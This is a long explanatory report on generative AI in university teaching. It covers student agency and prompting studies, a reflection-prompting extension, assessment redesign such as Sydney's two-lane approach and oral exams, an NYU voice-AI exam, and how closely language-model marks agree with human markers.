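For *The agency gap*, Essien and colleagues (2026) surveyed 145 higher education students in the UK and 164 in China. Student Voice AI, a company that analyses student surveys, summarises the results in *Perceived AI agency is associated with self-reported reflection* (2026). Students who reported more initiative, monitoring and decision-making when using AI also reported more reflection, and those who reported more reflection rated their own critical thinking more highly.

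These are associations between questionnaire answers. Feeling in control may encourage reflection, reflective students may take more control, or some students may rate themselves highly on everything. Essien and colleagues reject a causal reading and did not test whether anyone's thinking had improved.

Students can also misjudge what AI does for them. In Contractor and Reyes's study at Middlebury, access to AI raised test scores but didn't change students' ratings of their own knowledge. The researchers asked students with and without access how much AI had changed, or would have changed, their score on the second test. Students without access predicted a gain of 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the real difference. Those with access estimated 3.0 points, which was close to the real difference.

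### How much thinking students put into their prompts

Shakiba and Chaffey examined students' prompts for signs that they were exercising control. The first-year software engineering course they teach at the University of Sydney allows AI and teaches students to use it. Each week, students either submitted an ungraded journal of their AI conversations or declared that they had not used AI. Between weeks 4 and 13, 105 of the 145 students submitted a total of 962 prompts, and the other 40 declared no use at all.

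The usual scales for ranking intellectual work, such as Bloom's taxonomy, did not help Shakiba and Chaffey. Bloom's taxonomy ranks tasks from remembering up to creating, so a student who asks a chatbot to design a database has set a "creating" task, even if the chatbot does all the creating. Shakiba and Chaffey therefore defined six levels based on how much the student told the AI about her project, how much of the system her request covered, and whether she or the AI defined the problem. They did not consider the output.

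| Level | What the student does | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Delegating the problem | Passes on the task, for example by pasting in the assignment | 15.8% |
| 1. Looking up knowledge | Asks something any student could ask, such as what a primary key is | 25.1% |
| 2. Requesting components | Asks for one specific part, such as a formula or a screen | 17.9% |
| 3. Specifying constraints | Asks for a part and states what the wider system requires of it | 5.3% |
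| 4. Analysing existing systems | Brings an error or a result from her own work, with a question or a possible cause | 12.4% |
| 5. Exploring designs | Sets out alternatives or constraints to explore, and keeps the decision | 23.6% |

Shakiba and Chaffey emphasise that 84.2% of the prompts contained some contribution from the student. That figure is generous because it counts every factual question (level 1) as a contribution. In about 59% of the prompts, the student had at least broken the problem down or brought in something from her own project.

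In week 4, when students were working out what their system had to do, 48.1% of prompts were at level 5. That share fell to 26.5% in weeks 5 to 7, during design and prototyping, and to 9.5% from week 8, during building and testing. The share at level 4 rose from 6.4% to 17.9% over the same period, since students now had systems to diagnose. Factual questions became much more common in week 6, when the course moved to unfamiliar software, and peaked at 53% in week 9.

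The fall in level 5 does not mean that students stopped thinking. A student whose application has just crashed needs to find the fault, not a new set of designs. Shakiba and Chaffey therefore do not treat higher levels as better. Teaching may also explain some of the shift, because the week 4 lecture covered using language models to work out requirements.

Delegation seemed to increase near deadlines, from 13.3% of prompts to 19.8%, but the difference was no longer statistically reliable once the researchers accounted for some students writing far more prompts than others. They also followed 27 students who submitted journals in at least half of the weeks. About two thirds of the variation in level was between prompts by the same student, and the median student used five of the six levels. This fits Viberg and her co-authors' view that agency depends on the situation as well as the person.

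Shakiba and Chaffey report that students rarely specified constraints (level 3), even though the course had taught them to. This finding is weaker than it looks because it depends partly on who coded the prompts. Both researchers coded the same random sample of 261 prompts and agreed on 87.4%, but nearly all their disagreements were about whether a prompt belonged at level 3 or level 5. The table uses the coding of the first author, who usually chose level 5 in these cases. If the second author's choices were extended to all 962 prompts, level 3 would rise to about 16% and level 5 would fall to about 13%.

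The journals also relied on students to report their prompts honestly, and students who delegated most had the most reason to leave prompts out. The researchers did not test whether students who wrote higher-level prompts learned more. They advise against giving marks for reaching particular levels, because students would then write prompts to suit the scale.

### AI that tells students to think for themselves

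Some developers try to protect students' thinking with a second AI system that comments on how students use the first. Fan, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Agency-Preserving AI*, studied ChatWise, a browser extension of this kind that some of them had helped develop. When one student asked ChatGPT for "some possible options", ChatWise prompted the student to clarify the task, describe what they had already considered and say what they hoped to achieve.

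The participants were 18 graduate students at a European technical university, with backgrounds related to AI, human-computer interaction and learning analytics. Each reviewed a research paper or solved two easy programming problems with ChatGPT, first without ChatWise and then with it. They then designed improvements in groups. The researchers analysed 185 prompts with ChatWise's comments on them, 174 written reflections and the students' designs.

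Some students welcomed the comments, and one wrote that ChatWise had helped them "snap out of autopilot mode". In the conversation logs, students' next prompts tended to match ChatWise's suggestions when they were clarifying a task or explaining what they already thought. But students tended to bypass the suggestions when they wanted complete code, a full draft or small changes of wording. ChatWise therefore had little visible influence on some of the requests that handed the most thinking to AI.

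ChatWise also gave students feedback that didn't fit what they were doing. One had already solved the programming problem and wanted help with a small formatting error, but received a red warning about asking for direct assistance. Another followed its advice to break the problem into steps, but it then flagged the steps as too direct. A more experienced programmer found the advice too basic. Students also complained that comments covered the prompt window or disappeared before they could read them.

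Fan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agency to explain these complaints. Task agency is a student's control over how the work proceeds, cognitive agency is control over which thinking she does herself, and interaction agency is control over when and how AI takes part. Strengthening one can weaken another. If a system makes a student explain her reasoning before she continues, she may do more of the thinking but have less control over how she works. The paradox in the paper's title is that software meant to protect students' control also takes some of it away.

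"Paradox" may be too strong a word for what happened in the workshop. ChatWise did not alter ChatGPT's answers, and students could ignore its comments. Lecturers also tell students when to think for themselves, and few people call that a paradox. But a student can tell a lecturer that he has misunderstood her, and the lecturer can change his mind. The student whose steps ChatWise criticised wanted to reply to it but had no way to do so.

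The students' proposals mostly concerned this kind of control. They wanted ChatWise to remember earlier exchanges, accept corrections, keep old comments available, stay small until opened and let them set how it adapted to their experience. Ten of the 17 individual designs showed the comments before the student sends a prompt, because students had little reason to reflect once they had a ready-made answer. The researchers have not yet tested these ideas. The workshop showed how such a system can get in students' way, but it did not measure learning, so it doesn't show whether students would learn more without the system.

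### Teaching students to question the output

Teachers can also try to build these habits directly. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop on how language models work, how they fail and how to judge their answers. The pupils were aged 13 to 15 and attended a French middle school, so the study is weak evidence about undergraduates. Two days after the workshop, the researchers gave 76 attendees and 40 non-attendees six science problems to solve with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but the researchers had left important information out of half of these prompts without telling the pupils.

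Pupils who attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% for the other group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other group. Their final answers were also slightly better, averaging 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

This is evidence that a short workshop can change how pupils use AI for a few days. It doesn't show that they learned more science, since they had the chatbot throughout. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable rather than at random, and they excluded 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. The pupils' ability to tell complete prompts from incomplete ones did not improve significantly. Their scores on self-report questionnaires about AI and their own thinking predicted neither their behaviour nor their results.

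Puppart and Aru (2025) reported that brief AI literacy teaching did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations. Their result and the French one can both be right. A pupil can notice that a prompt lacks information by comparing it with the problem in front of her, but she usually has to know something about the subject to notice that a fluent answer is false, and general lessons about AI's mistakes cannot supply that knowledge.

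Teaching students to use AI better does not always raise their test scores. Contractor and Reyes describe two experiments with written guidance on how to use AI. In Gallegos (2026), the guidance raised later test scores by 0.22 SD. In Franco and colleagues (2026), it made students less likely to paste questions into the chatbot but did not raise their exam scores. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) reports that brief instruction improved learning-oriented prompting in a university programming course. The study randomly assigned students to different kinds of instruction and tested them on paper, without AI, about six weeks later. Studies of AI literacy need a test like this to show more than a change in prompting.

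### Attempts, hints and unaided practice

Lecturers could ask students to attempt a problem before they turn to AI. A student who has tried can compare her own attempt with the AI's answer, and she knows which part she could not do. This is sensible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that randomly varied how learners used the same AI tool, but none isolated the effect of attempting the problem first. In the ChatWise workshop, three students said they were less willing to reflect once ChatGPT had given them a finished solution, which at least suggests that the order matters.

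There is better evidence for giving students hints instead of answers. In the Turkish experiment, pupils whose chatbot gave hints scored 0.18 SD higher in the later exam than pupils with the standard version. Liu and colleagues (2026) found that people who asked AI for hints later did 0.29 SD better on unaided problems than people who asked for answers, though participants chose what to ask for, so the hints may not have caused the difference. Hou and colleagues (2026) found that another kind of guidance, a structured sequence of prompts, raised scores by 0.78 SD. But Bassner and colleagues (2026) found no clear difference in knowledge between students who used a tutor designed to guide them step by step and students who used ordinary ChatGPT. Students can also easily avoid a tool that withholds answers by opening another chatbot.

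Students can also practise later without AI. The second session at Middlebury shows why this is useful, because only unaided work revealed that the students with the best essays had kept no advantage. It does not show that unaided practice would have reversed the loss. Testing that would require giving such practice to some students after AI-assisted work and not to others, which none of the six experiments did.

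The timing of unaided practice also matters, because students need time to fix the gaps it reveals. Suppose the history student has to explain the causes of the famine to her seminar group, without notes, a week after drafting her essay with a chatbot. If she can't, she still has time to go back to the reading, which she wouldn't have if her first attempt without AI were the final examination.

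## How can assessment show what students can do and judge for themselves?

The history student's lecturer can tell that her argument is good, but not whether she worked it out herself, recognised it as the best of the chatbot's suggestions or took the first one. This is a problem of validity, meaning how far an assessment result supports the conclusions people draw from it. If a chatbot weighed the evidence, an Upper Second doesn't show that the student can weigh evidence, even if the essay deserved that mark.

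Times Higher Education's *GenAI has not broken assessment* points out that there was always a gap between what students submit and what they understand, and that AI has widened it. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes a course at New York University (NYU) where students submitted thoughtful project analyses, but many could not explain a single decision from their own work when the teachers questioned them in class.

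Northeastern University's *Assessment in an AI-Ubiquitous World* reports that AI agents can complete online coursework without the student, so moving coursework online does not help show what students can do. A University of Sydney town hall in April 2025 included case studies of AI completing quizzes and assisting in online oral exams. So quiz scores and activity records no longer show even that the student took part.

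Universities need evidence of what students can do without AI and of their evaluative judgement, which is the ability to tell how good a piece of work is, including their own. Students need this judgement to decide whether an AI's answer is worth using.

### Rules and redesigned tasks

Many universities responded to AI by telling students how they may use it. Corbin, Dawson and Liu (2025), in *Talk is cheap*, call this a discursive change, because it consists only of instructions that students can ignore. A structural change alters the task itself. Stuff's *Assessment in the age of AI* (2025) gives their examples of structural changes. One replaces an instruction to use AI only for editing a take-home essay with writing in class over several sessions, where a teacher can watch the work develop. Another replaces a ban on AI in programming with a live, assessed conversation about the choices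 a student made.

Traffic-light schemes are discursive. They typically label each task red (no AI), amber (some AI) or green (AI allowed). Corbin and colleagues object that the name creates an "enforcement illusion" by suggesting enforcement that doesn't exist. Drivers stop at a red light partly because of cameras, police and other cars, but a student at home can ignore a red label without anyone knowing. Times Higher Education's *Universities’ AI safeguards promote ‘enforcement illusion’* (2025) reports Corbin and colleagues' concern that the illusion gives markers false confidence and may disadvantage students who follow the rules, who compete with others who don't.

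Mike Perkins and colleagues' AI Assessment Scale is more detailed. Its five levels run from no AI, through AI for planning and AI for collaboration, to full use and exploration. A department can enforce the first level by holding the task in a supervised room, and there is little to enforce at the highest levels because they allow AI throughout. The middle levels are harder to enforce because a lecturer who receives a take-home essay cannot see whether a chatbot only planned it or also drafted it, and AI detectors make too many mistakes to settle the question.

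The middle levels can also be unclear to an honest student. Bassett (2026), in *Blinded by the (traffic) lights*, argues that one piece of work can satisfy and violate adjacent levels at the same time. Suppose a student asks a chatbot for an outline, receives it in full sentences and keeps three of them. She used AI for planning, as the rule allowed, but she also submitted generated text.

Carrigan (2026) defends such rules, arguing that they start conversations about AI from which shared norms can develop, and that clear expectations allow more precise misconduct procedures. Corbin and colleagues reply that the time spent on rules could go into redesigning tasks. Each argument is persuasive for some tasks. A student who ignores the instruction on a practice draft mostly harms her own learning, so clear advice may be enough. If the work counts towards a degree, she also gains marks that the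 university cannot justify.

The distinction is less clear than it sounds, because a ban on phones in an exam hall is also an instruction. The ban works better than a red label because an invigilator can see a phone. A department can test any AI rule by asking whether anyone could tell if a student ignored it.

### Sydney's secure and open assessments

The University of Sydney has built this test into its "two-lane approach", which works as follows:

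1. Staff decide what each assessment is for. University of Sydney's *Frequently asked questions about the two-lane approach to assessment* assigns tasks that certify learning to lane 1 (secure) and tasks that help students learn to lane 2 (open).
2. Students complete secure tasks in person, under supervision. The examiner can ban AI or allow it in a controlled form. Bridgeman and Liu (2025), in *Sydney Uni students will use ChatGPT, so let’s teach them how*, list interactive orals, demonstrations, observations of skills and sometimes exams.
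3. In open tasks, students may use any relevant tool, and staff may not restrict AI. As Bridgeman and Liu put it, the university has "essentially banned the banning of AI" there.
4. Each degree and its components, such as majors, need an Assessment Plan to guide the redesign and ensure that every student's route through the degree meets national standards.

Lane 1 applies mainly across the whole degree, so a single subject does not have to assess everything it teaches under secure conditions. The middle levels of the AI Assessment Scale do not apply to unsupervised work, because Sydney does not set rules for such work if it cannot check that students follow them.

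The University of Sydney's *Navigating AI in Higher Education* says that staff had sorted all existing assessments for 2025 into the two lanes and would redesign courses in 2026. The idea has spread, and Curtin University's *GenAI Guidance for Curtin Educators in 2026* has a section on it. However, no evaluation of the two-lane approach's effects on learning appears to be public yet. Danny Liu helped write both *Talk is cheap* and the article defending Sydney's scheme, so the two are not independent support for it. Comparing each student's results in the two lanes would be a useful check. If many students do well in open tasks and badly in secure ones on the same material, the open results were poor evidence of what they could do alone.

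The strongest criticism concerns disabled students and others who benefit from flexible tasks. *The off-ramp* argues that the approach will reverse progress in inclusive education, because only secure tasks will count when a university has to defend its degrees. This is a real danger if departments take "secure" to mean a timed, handwritten exam. Letting students choose between supervised formats reduces the danger but costs more to run.

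### Assessing across a whole degree

Australia's higher education regulator, the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA), has published guidance on where to put secure tasks. *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* (Lodge and Bearman, 2025) sets out three pathways. A university can confirm students' learning across the whole degree, in every unit (a single subject or module), or across the degree with some checks within units.

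In a hypothetical degree with 24 units and 200 students, one secure task per unit means 4,800 assessments. Eight secure tasks spread over the degree mean only 1,600, which leaves time for orals or practical work. But students could pass several units before anyone confirms that they can do the work, and a bad day at one of the eight tasks matters more. Checking every unit reveals problems earlier but puts pressure on staff to choose the quickest secure format, usually an exam.

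The guidance builds on principles in TEQSA's *Assessment reform for the age of artificial intelligence* (2023), which said that trustworthy judgements about learning need several kinds of assessment, suited to the context. The University of New England, for example, combines the pathways. It requires a check in every unit by default, but school committees can approve alternatives, and its humanities and social sciences staff have chosen to assess at strategic points across the degree. Adelaide University (2025) also allows exceptions to its usual assessment rules when an approved plan for the whole degree justifies them.

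The 2025 text is guidance, and the University of New England said it had expected a formal statement from the regulator instead. *Australia needs clearer rules on when students can use AI* (2026) says TEQSA announced a "regulatory-led framework" beginning in 2026, but this short article is weak evidence for such a large change.

### The teachers who have to redesign the tasks

For *The wicked problem of AI and assessment*, Corbin, Bearman and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 unit chairs, the teachers who run individual subjects, at a large Australian university in late 2024. Faculty leaders had recommended the chairs for interesting work on assessment, so they were probably more engaged than most of their colleagues.

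The unit chairs disagreed about what the problem was. One thought a ban was unrealistic because graduates would use AI at work, while another thought students were finishing university "knowing zero". One chair had let students choose between a version of the task with AI and one without, each with its own marking criteria. This protected students' agency but doubled the assessment, and the chair called it "a bit of a nightmare". Another feared that students would avoid a unit with harder assessments, and did not want to be the only one to change.

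Corbin and colleagues conclude that this is a "wicked problem". The planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber introduced the term in 1973 for problems with no agreed definition, no clear point at which they are solved and no solution without drawbacks. Teachers should therefore be allowed to compromise, differ from other departments and keep revising.

The researchers found all ten of Rittel and Webber's characteristics of wicked problems, but they had sorted the interviews under those ten headings, so the finding is weaker evidence than it seems. Calling a problem wicked can also discourage useful tests. Several teachers said they couldn't tell whether their changes had worked, but a department can at least find out whether students can explain the work they submit.

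The interviews are more informative about teachers' own agency. One teacher tried to introduce supervised exams, but the university would not provide rooms or computers. Others lacked the time to redesign their assessments. Like the lecturer with the marking tool, these teachers are responsible for more than they control, and permission to compromise does not provide the rooms, computers or time they need.

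### Exams, orals, process records and assessed use of AI

Each way of gathering better evidence has its own costs.

| Method | What it can show | Staff time | Who may lose out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised exam | What a student can do alone in a limited time | Marking, invigilation and rooms | Slow or anxious writers; some disabled students |
| Oral defence | Whether a student can explain and adapt an argument | Roughly 10 to 20 minutes per student, plus scheduling | Second-language speakers; students with speech disabilities |
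| Process record | How the work developed, if the record is complete and genuine | Reading drafts and logs, which can take longer than reading the essay | Students who work on paper or keep poor records |
| Assessed use of AI | Whether a student can direct an AI tool and judge its output | Preparing new material and marking students' reasons | Students with little practice or, at home, no access to paid tools |

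One unit chair wanted exams back on campus because staff could not otherwise be sure the work was the student's own. Another warned that rigid tasks "just test compliance rather than creativity". Exams also suit some questions better than others. Two hours is too short to research an unfamiliar archive, but long enough for a student to explain why she trusts one source more than another.

Oral exams can take less staff time than essays. The University of Dayton's *The cheat proof assessment* (2025) compares 15 minutes to mark a five-page paper with a 10-minute interview. For 30 students, that is 450 minutes of marking or 300 minutes of interviews. The saving disappears if the interview is added to the paper instead of replacing it, or if staff need time afterwards to settle the mark. One unit chair calculated that ten minutes each for 250 students would take 2,500 minutes, or almost 42 hours.

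Scheduling adds to this. The teacher in Faculty Focus' *What I learned from giving 71 oral exams in 12 days* had six no-shows and two late changes, and also found grading students face to face intense. Retakes, though, are easier to arrange than for a written exam. In the University of Pennsylvania Almanac, a teacher describes offering a 15-minute retake to anyone who wants one, and under 10% of students ask. Corbin, Boud and colleagues warn in *Managing AI in education* that orals may also be biased against students whose second language is English.

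Process records, such as drafts, version histories and saved prompts, show more than a finished essay if they are genuine. One weakness of Shakiba and Chaffey's prompt journals was that students chose what to submit. AI can also write a plausible early draft, including mistakes. Records are more useful when the teacher discusses them with the student and asks why a paragraph changed.

Tasks that assess how students use AI have a similar weakness when students do them at home. If students are asked to criticise a chatbot's answer, they can get a second chatbot to write the criticism. A university that wants evidence of students' judgement about AI output therefore has to secure that task too, which Sydney's rules allow.

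### The oral exam that software ran and graded

Ipeirotis and Rizakos tried to keep the oral exam while removing most of the staff time it requires. In late 2025, all 36 students on their NYU course took a final exam with a voice agent, from home and at a time of their choice. Separate parts of the system handled the identity check, questions about decisions in the student's own project, and discussion of a case from the course.

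Three AI models, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5, then marked each transcript separately on five criteria. Each model received the others' marks and reasons and could revise its own. Finally, Claude combined the results into a mark out of 20 and a page of feedback with quotations from the exam.

*Scalable oral exams with an ElevenLabs voice AI agent* quotes Ipeirotis's blog post as putting the total cost at $15. The Decoder's *NYU professor fights AI cheating with AI-powered oral exams* reports his estimate of about 25 minutes per exam and his comparison with 30 hours of staff time worth $750. The later paper revises his figures to an average of 22 minutes per exam and $10.30 for grading, with a $99 monthly subscription covering the voice service.

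The oral exam tests whether students can reason aloud and answer follow-up questions, which an essay cannot do. Of the 30 students who completed a survey, 70% agreed that the exam tested their understanding. But 83% found it more stressful than a written exam, and only 13% preferred it to other formats.

Some of this stress came from faults in the system. In 31% of its question turns, the agent asked several questions at once. It interrupted with "Are you there?" after five seconds of silence, while students were thinking. It was supposed to pick one of eight cases at random, but chose the same one in six of the first seven exams. For a second group of 37 students in spring 2026, the teachers fixed the random choice in code and cut the share of turns with multiple questions to 11%. The share of students who found the exam more stressful fell to 63%, though several things had changed at once.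 An international student from the first group said the difficulty was sometimes expressing ideas in English under pressure rather than knowing the material. But some students with anxiety-related accommodations found the AI less stressful than typical exams.

The examiners left most of their judgement to software, although the students had to show their own. When the models marked separately in 2025, Gemini averaged 16.3 out of 20 and Claude 13.0. All three gave the same score on only 29% of the individual criteria, but this rose to 74% after they were given each other's marks and reasons. Ipeirotis and Rizakos see the increase as evidence of reasoning, because the models cited the transcript when they changed a score. That does not rule out anchoring, in which a score already seen influences the next one, because a model can also find a quotation to support a score it has just been given.

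The teachers marked all 36 exams in the first group themselves. The instructor's marks were closest to those from Gemini, the model that gave the highest marks, but he accepted most of the stricter scores after reading the evidence for them. He may have been too lenient at first, or he may have been swayed by reading a ready-made argument for a lower mark. Only a comparison with experts who had not seen the AI marks could show which explanation is right, and Ipeirotis and Rizakos say they have not done one.

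By spring, the protocol sent an exam to a person only if the models still disagreed by more than a set amount, which happened for one student out of 37. The rule misses any error that all three models share, such as marking down an unusual but correct answer. The university also gave up some of what examiners learn by listening. Ipeirotis and Rizakos concede that a human examiner would notice by the third or fourth exam which topics a class had not understood. They learned from the final scores that students were weak on designing experiments, and gave the topic more time the following term.

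The exam is also not secure in Sydney's sense. Students recorded themselves on webcam, but a second AI could still feed them answers through a headset. Ipeirotis and Rizakos claim only that their exam is better than no oral exam, which they consider the realistic alternative for most courses. That argument is more convincing for practice than for a final exam. NYU's Stern School of Business now offers the tool to instructors at any institution, free during its trial phase and without an approval step.

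### A redesigned essay module for 200 students

Suppose the famine essay belongs to a module with 200 students, whose only assessment is a 2,000-word essay written at home. The department wants evidence of what students can argue without AI and of how well they judge AI output. It could reorganise the module like this:

1. In week 4, seminar groups criticise an AI-generated answer together, without marks, so that the format is familiar.
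2. In week 6, students submit a 1,000-word essay, using any tools they like. They receive short comments but no mark.
3. In week 10, they attend a two-hour supervised session without devices. In the first hour, each student receives a new source and writes about 600 words on whether it changes the argument of her essay. This counts for 60% of the module.
4. In the second hour, everyone receives the same printed AI answer to a related question. It contains ten numbered claims, five sound and five faulty. Students decide which to keep, explain each decision from their reading, and say which degree band the answer deserves and why. This counts for 40%.

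The history student could still ask a chatbot for five arguments in week 6, but by week 10 she would need to understand the one she chose. She would also have had four weeks to act on the comments. Her marks would now depend on her knowledge, which would restore the incentive that disappeared in Contractor and Reyes's model when AI wrote the essay.

The task should include sound claims as well as flawed ones, because otherwise a student could do well by rejecting everything. A decision to accept or reject a claim should earn credit only if the student gives a good reason, since guessing would get about half the decisions right. Markers should also accept a degree band that differs from their own if the student defends it well. The lecturer can start from a real chatbot answer, but has to check every claim and adjust the mix of sound and flawed claims.

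The table estimates staff hours and includes a version in which a ten-minute oral replaces the first hour of writing. At Dayton's rate of three minutes per page, marking the current eight-page essay takes 24 minutes. The other assumptions are 6 minutes for comments on the open essay, 9 for marking the unaided writing and 6 for the AI critique. Each oral takes 15 minutes including marking, and 17 students miss theirs, in line with the no-shows reported in Faculty Focus. A colleague checks 20 students' work in every version.

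| Task | Current essay | Two written parts | Oral and AI critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the assessment | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Marking or commenting on the essay | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Invigilation (two rooms, four people) | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Separate arrangements for disabled students | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Assessing unaided work | 0 | 30 | 54 |
| Marking the AI critique | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Second marking | 8 | 5 | 7 |
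| **Total hours** | **90** | **98** | **120** |

The written version takes 8 hours more than the current essay, and the oral version 30 more. These figures depend heavily on how long marking takes now. If the department allows only 15 minutes per essay, the current module takes about 57 hours, and the written version would add 41. Dropping the comments on the open essay would save 20 hours, but students would lose the chance to correct mistakes before the session. A department that follows TEQSA's whole-degree pathway could save more by securing only some of its modules.

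The oral version is worth the extra time mainly where the course teaches speaking. The written version is fairer for most history students, provided that those who need more time or a computer get it and those who cannot write under these conditions can take the oral instead. The department cannot tell from six hundred words written in an hour whether a student can sustain a long argument over weeks of research, so it would have to assess that elsewhere in the degree, for example with a dissertation that students defend in person.

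## How closely do AI marks agree with human marks?

Marking, comments and second marking take up 75 of the 98 staff hours in the written version of the redesigned module, so the department has good reason to ask whether software could do some of that work. Researchers usually test this by giving a language model work that people have already marked and comparing the two sets of marks. The results vary widely with the task. On one computing exam, the best model's marks were closer to the human graders' marks than the graders' marks were to each other. On psychology coursework at one university, AI put only 35% of essays in the same degree band as human markers had.

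### What the model receives and returns

A marking program sends the model a long prompt for each essay or answer. The prompt usually gives the model a role, such as an experienced examiner, followed by the question, the marking criteria (the rubric) and the student's work. It may also include a model answer or marked sample essays, and it ends with instructions about the output. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) asked for a whole-number mark in a fixed format that software could read, and told the models to credit correct methods that the model solution did not use.

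Small choices in the prompt can change the marks, so researchers often try several versions. For OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, published in May 2026, a Cambridge-led team varied three things:

- **Criteria:** no rubric, only the grade boundaries, or the full rubric.
- **Spread of marks:** no information, the usual distribution of marks, or that distribution with an instruction not to bunch marks in the middle.
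- **Method:** one overall mark, a judgement on each criterion that the model then combines, or a degree band first and a mark within it.

Three options for each of the three make 27 prompts per model.

Many programs also ask for a written reason, but the reason and the mark can contradict each other. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) checked two runs in which models gave many students zero on a programming question. The written reason listed work that deserved partial credit for 20% of the zero marks in one run and 43% in the other. If a lecturer passed such a reason on to a student, it would not explain the mark she got.

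### Five ways to measure agreement

In an invented example, a lecturer and two programs mark the same five essays. On the usual UK scale, a First starts at 70, an Upper Second at 60, a Lower Second at 50 and a Third at 40, and a mark below 40 is a fail.

| | Essay 1 | Essay 2 | Essay 3 | Essay 4 | Essay 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecturer | 45 | 55 | 62 | 68 | 74 |
| Program A | 51 | 57 | 61 | 65 | 68 |
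| Program B | 50 | 60 | 67 | 73 | 79 |

Exact agreement, the share of essays that get an identical mark from the program and a human, is zero for both programs. This is a strict test on a 100-point scale, because two careful people seldom give an essay the same mark either.

Band agreement is the share of essays for which the AI and human marks fall in the same degree band. It is 60% for Program A and 40% for Program B. Students care about this measure, but it counts marks of 60 and 69 as agreement and marks of 69 and 70 as disagreement. The average difference in marks, which avoids this problem, is 3.6 for Program A and 5 for Program B.

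Rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) measures how closely two markers agree on the order of the essays. It ranges from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order). Both programs score 1 because they rank the essays in the same order as the lecturer.

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements most:

QWK = 1 − (Σ*wO* / Σ*wE*)

*O* is the share of essays that received a given pair of bands from the two markers. *E* is the share that would receive that pair by chance if each marker gave out the same number of Firsts, Upper Seconds and so on at random. The weight *w* is the square of the distance between the two bands. A QWK of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For Program A, the average squared distance is 0.4, compared with 1.28 by chance, so its QWK is 1 − 0.4/1.28, or 0.69. Program B also scores 0.69.

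The two programs therefore have the same rank correlation and the same QWK, but Program A takes a First away from the fifth essay, while Program B gives one to the fourth. No single figure would show this difference, so a department would have to look at the errors across the whole range of marks.

### Human marks as a benchmark

In all these measures, the human mark counts as correct, although human graders also disagree with each other. At King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia, two people independently graded each of 570 computer vision exams for Habibullah and colleagues' study. The two totals for each exam differed by an average of 2.61 marks out of 35. The graders worked in fixed pairs, and the average gap ranged from 0.85 marks in one pair to 3.55 in another.

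Human markers can agree much less on essays. At Durham University, Yeadon and colleagues had five experienced markers grade 55 scripts, each containing five physics essays of about 300 words. Pairs of markers differed by an average of 6.84 marks out of 100, and they hardly agreed on which scripts were better, with an average rank correlation of 0.05.

With a benchmark this unreliable, a program can look accurate without telling good work from bad. When the Durham researchers gave five AI models the marking guidance and sample essays with their marks, the models' combined average error fell from 13.4 marks to 3.2, less than half the gap between two human markers. But the rank correlation with the average human mark was 0.03. The models had learned where marks usually fall and were giving most scripts a mark close to that.

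This doesn't prove that the models are bad at judging essays. If two markers' scores correlate at only 0.05, a standard formula for combining unreliable measurements suggests that even a perfect marker's scores would correlate with the average of all five at less than 0.5. Yeadon and colleagues accept that the task was a poor way to rank students. They advise departments to check first whether their own markers agree, because examples and guidance are unlikely to help a model reproduce a ranking that human markers don't agree on.

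### The psychology essays

OpRaise is the most detailed recent test on real university essays. 125 students volunteered 761 psychology essays submitted for assessment between 2022 and 2025, from 50 modules and all years of study. The researchers compared the official marks, which the universities had already moderated, with marks from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They chose the best of 27 prompts for each model and combined the three models' marks, giving more weight to the more accurate models.

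The table shows the combined results. The exam conditions come from the University of Cambridge's account of the study.

| University | Essays | Conditions | Same band | Average difference | QWK | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | Invigilated exams | 63% | 5.2 marks | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 172 | Exams and coursework | 53% | 5.2 marks | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | Coursework | 35% | 8.3 marks | 0.33 | 0.36 |

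Cambridge reported that AI matched the human band "around half the time". That is roughly the average of the three universities' match rates, but Manchester Metropolitan supplied 60% of the essays, and the rate across all 761 essays was about 44%. Both figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the prompts using 153 of the essays and then included them in the results.

OpRaise concludes that band agreement was too low at all three universities for any use of AI marking. At Cambridge, however, the QWK was close to what one would expect between two human markers. Two people marking independently would also put many essays in different bands, so 63% agreement is hard to judge without knowing how many. The 35% at Manchester Metropolitan is easier to judge, because the low rank correlation shows that the models often ranked the essays differently too.

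The researchers suspect that the universities' results differ because marks were closest together at Cambridge and most spread out at Manchester Metropolitan. This could explain the differences in band agreement, since a program that gives everyone a middling mark will often be right where most marks are middling. But it doesn't explain why the rank correlations were highest at Cambridge, since essays of similar quality are normally harder to put in order. Exam answers may be easier to compare than coursework from many different assignments, or Cambridge's markers may have been more consistent. The study can't separate these explanations because the universities differed in their exam conditions as well as their students.

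Volunteers may also differ from other students. They contributed about six essays each, so the sample is less varied than 761 essays by different students would be. All the essays were in psychology, and the results may not apply to other subjects, such as history. OpRaise therefore recommends that each university test the exact system it is considering on its own assessments.

### Consistent marks and agreement between models

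The models usually gave an essay the same mark each time. When OpRaise had them mark 100 of the essays repeatedly over five days, Gemini gave identical marks 99% of the time, Claude 98% and GPT 84%.

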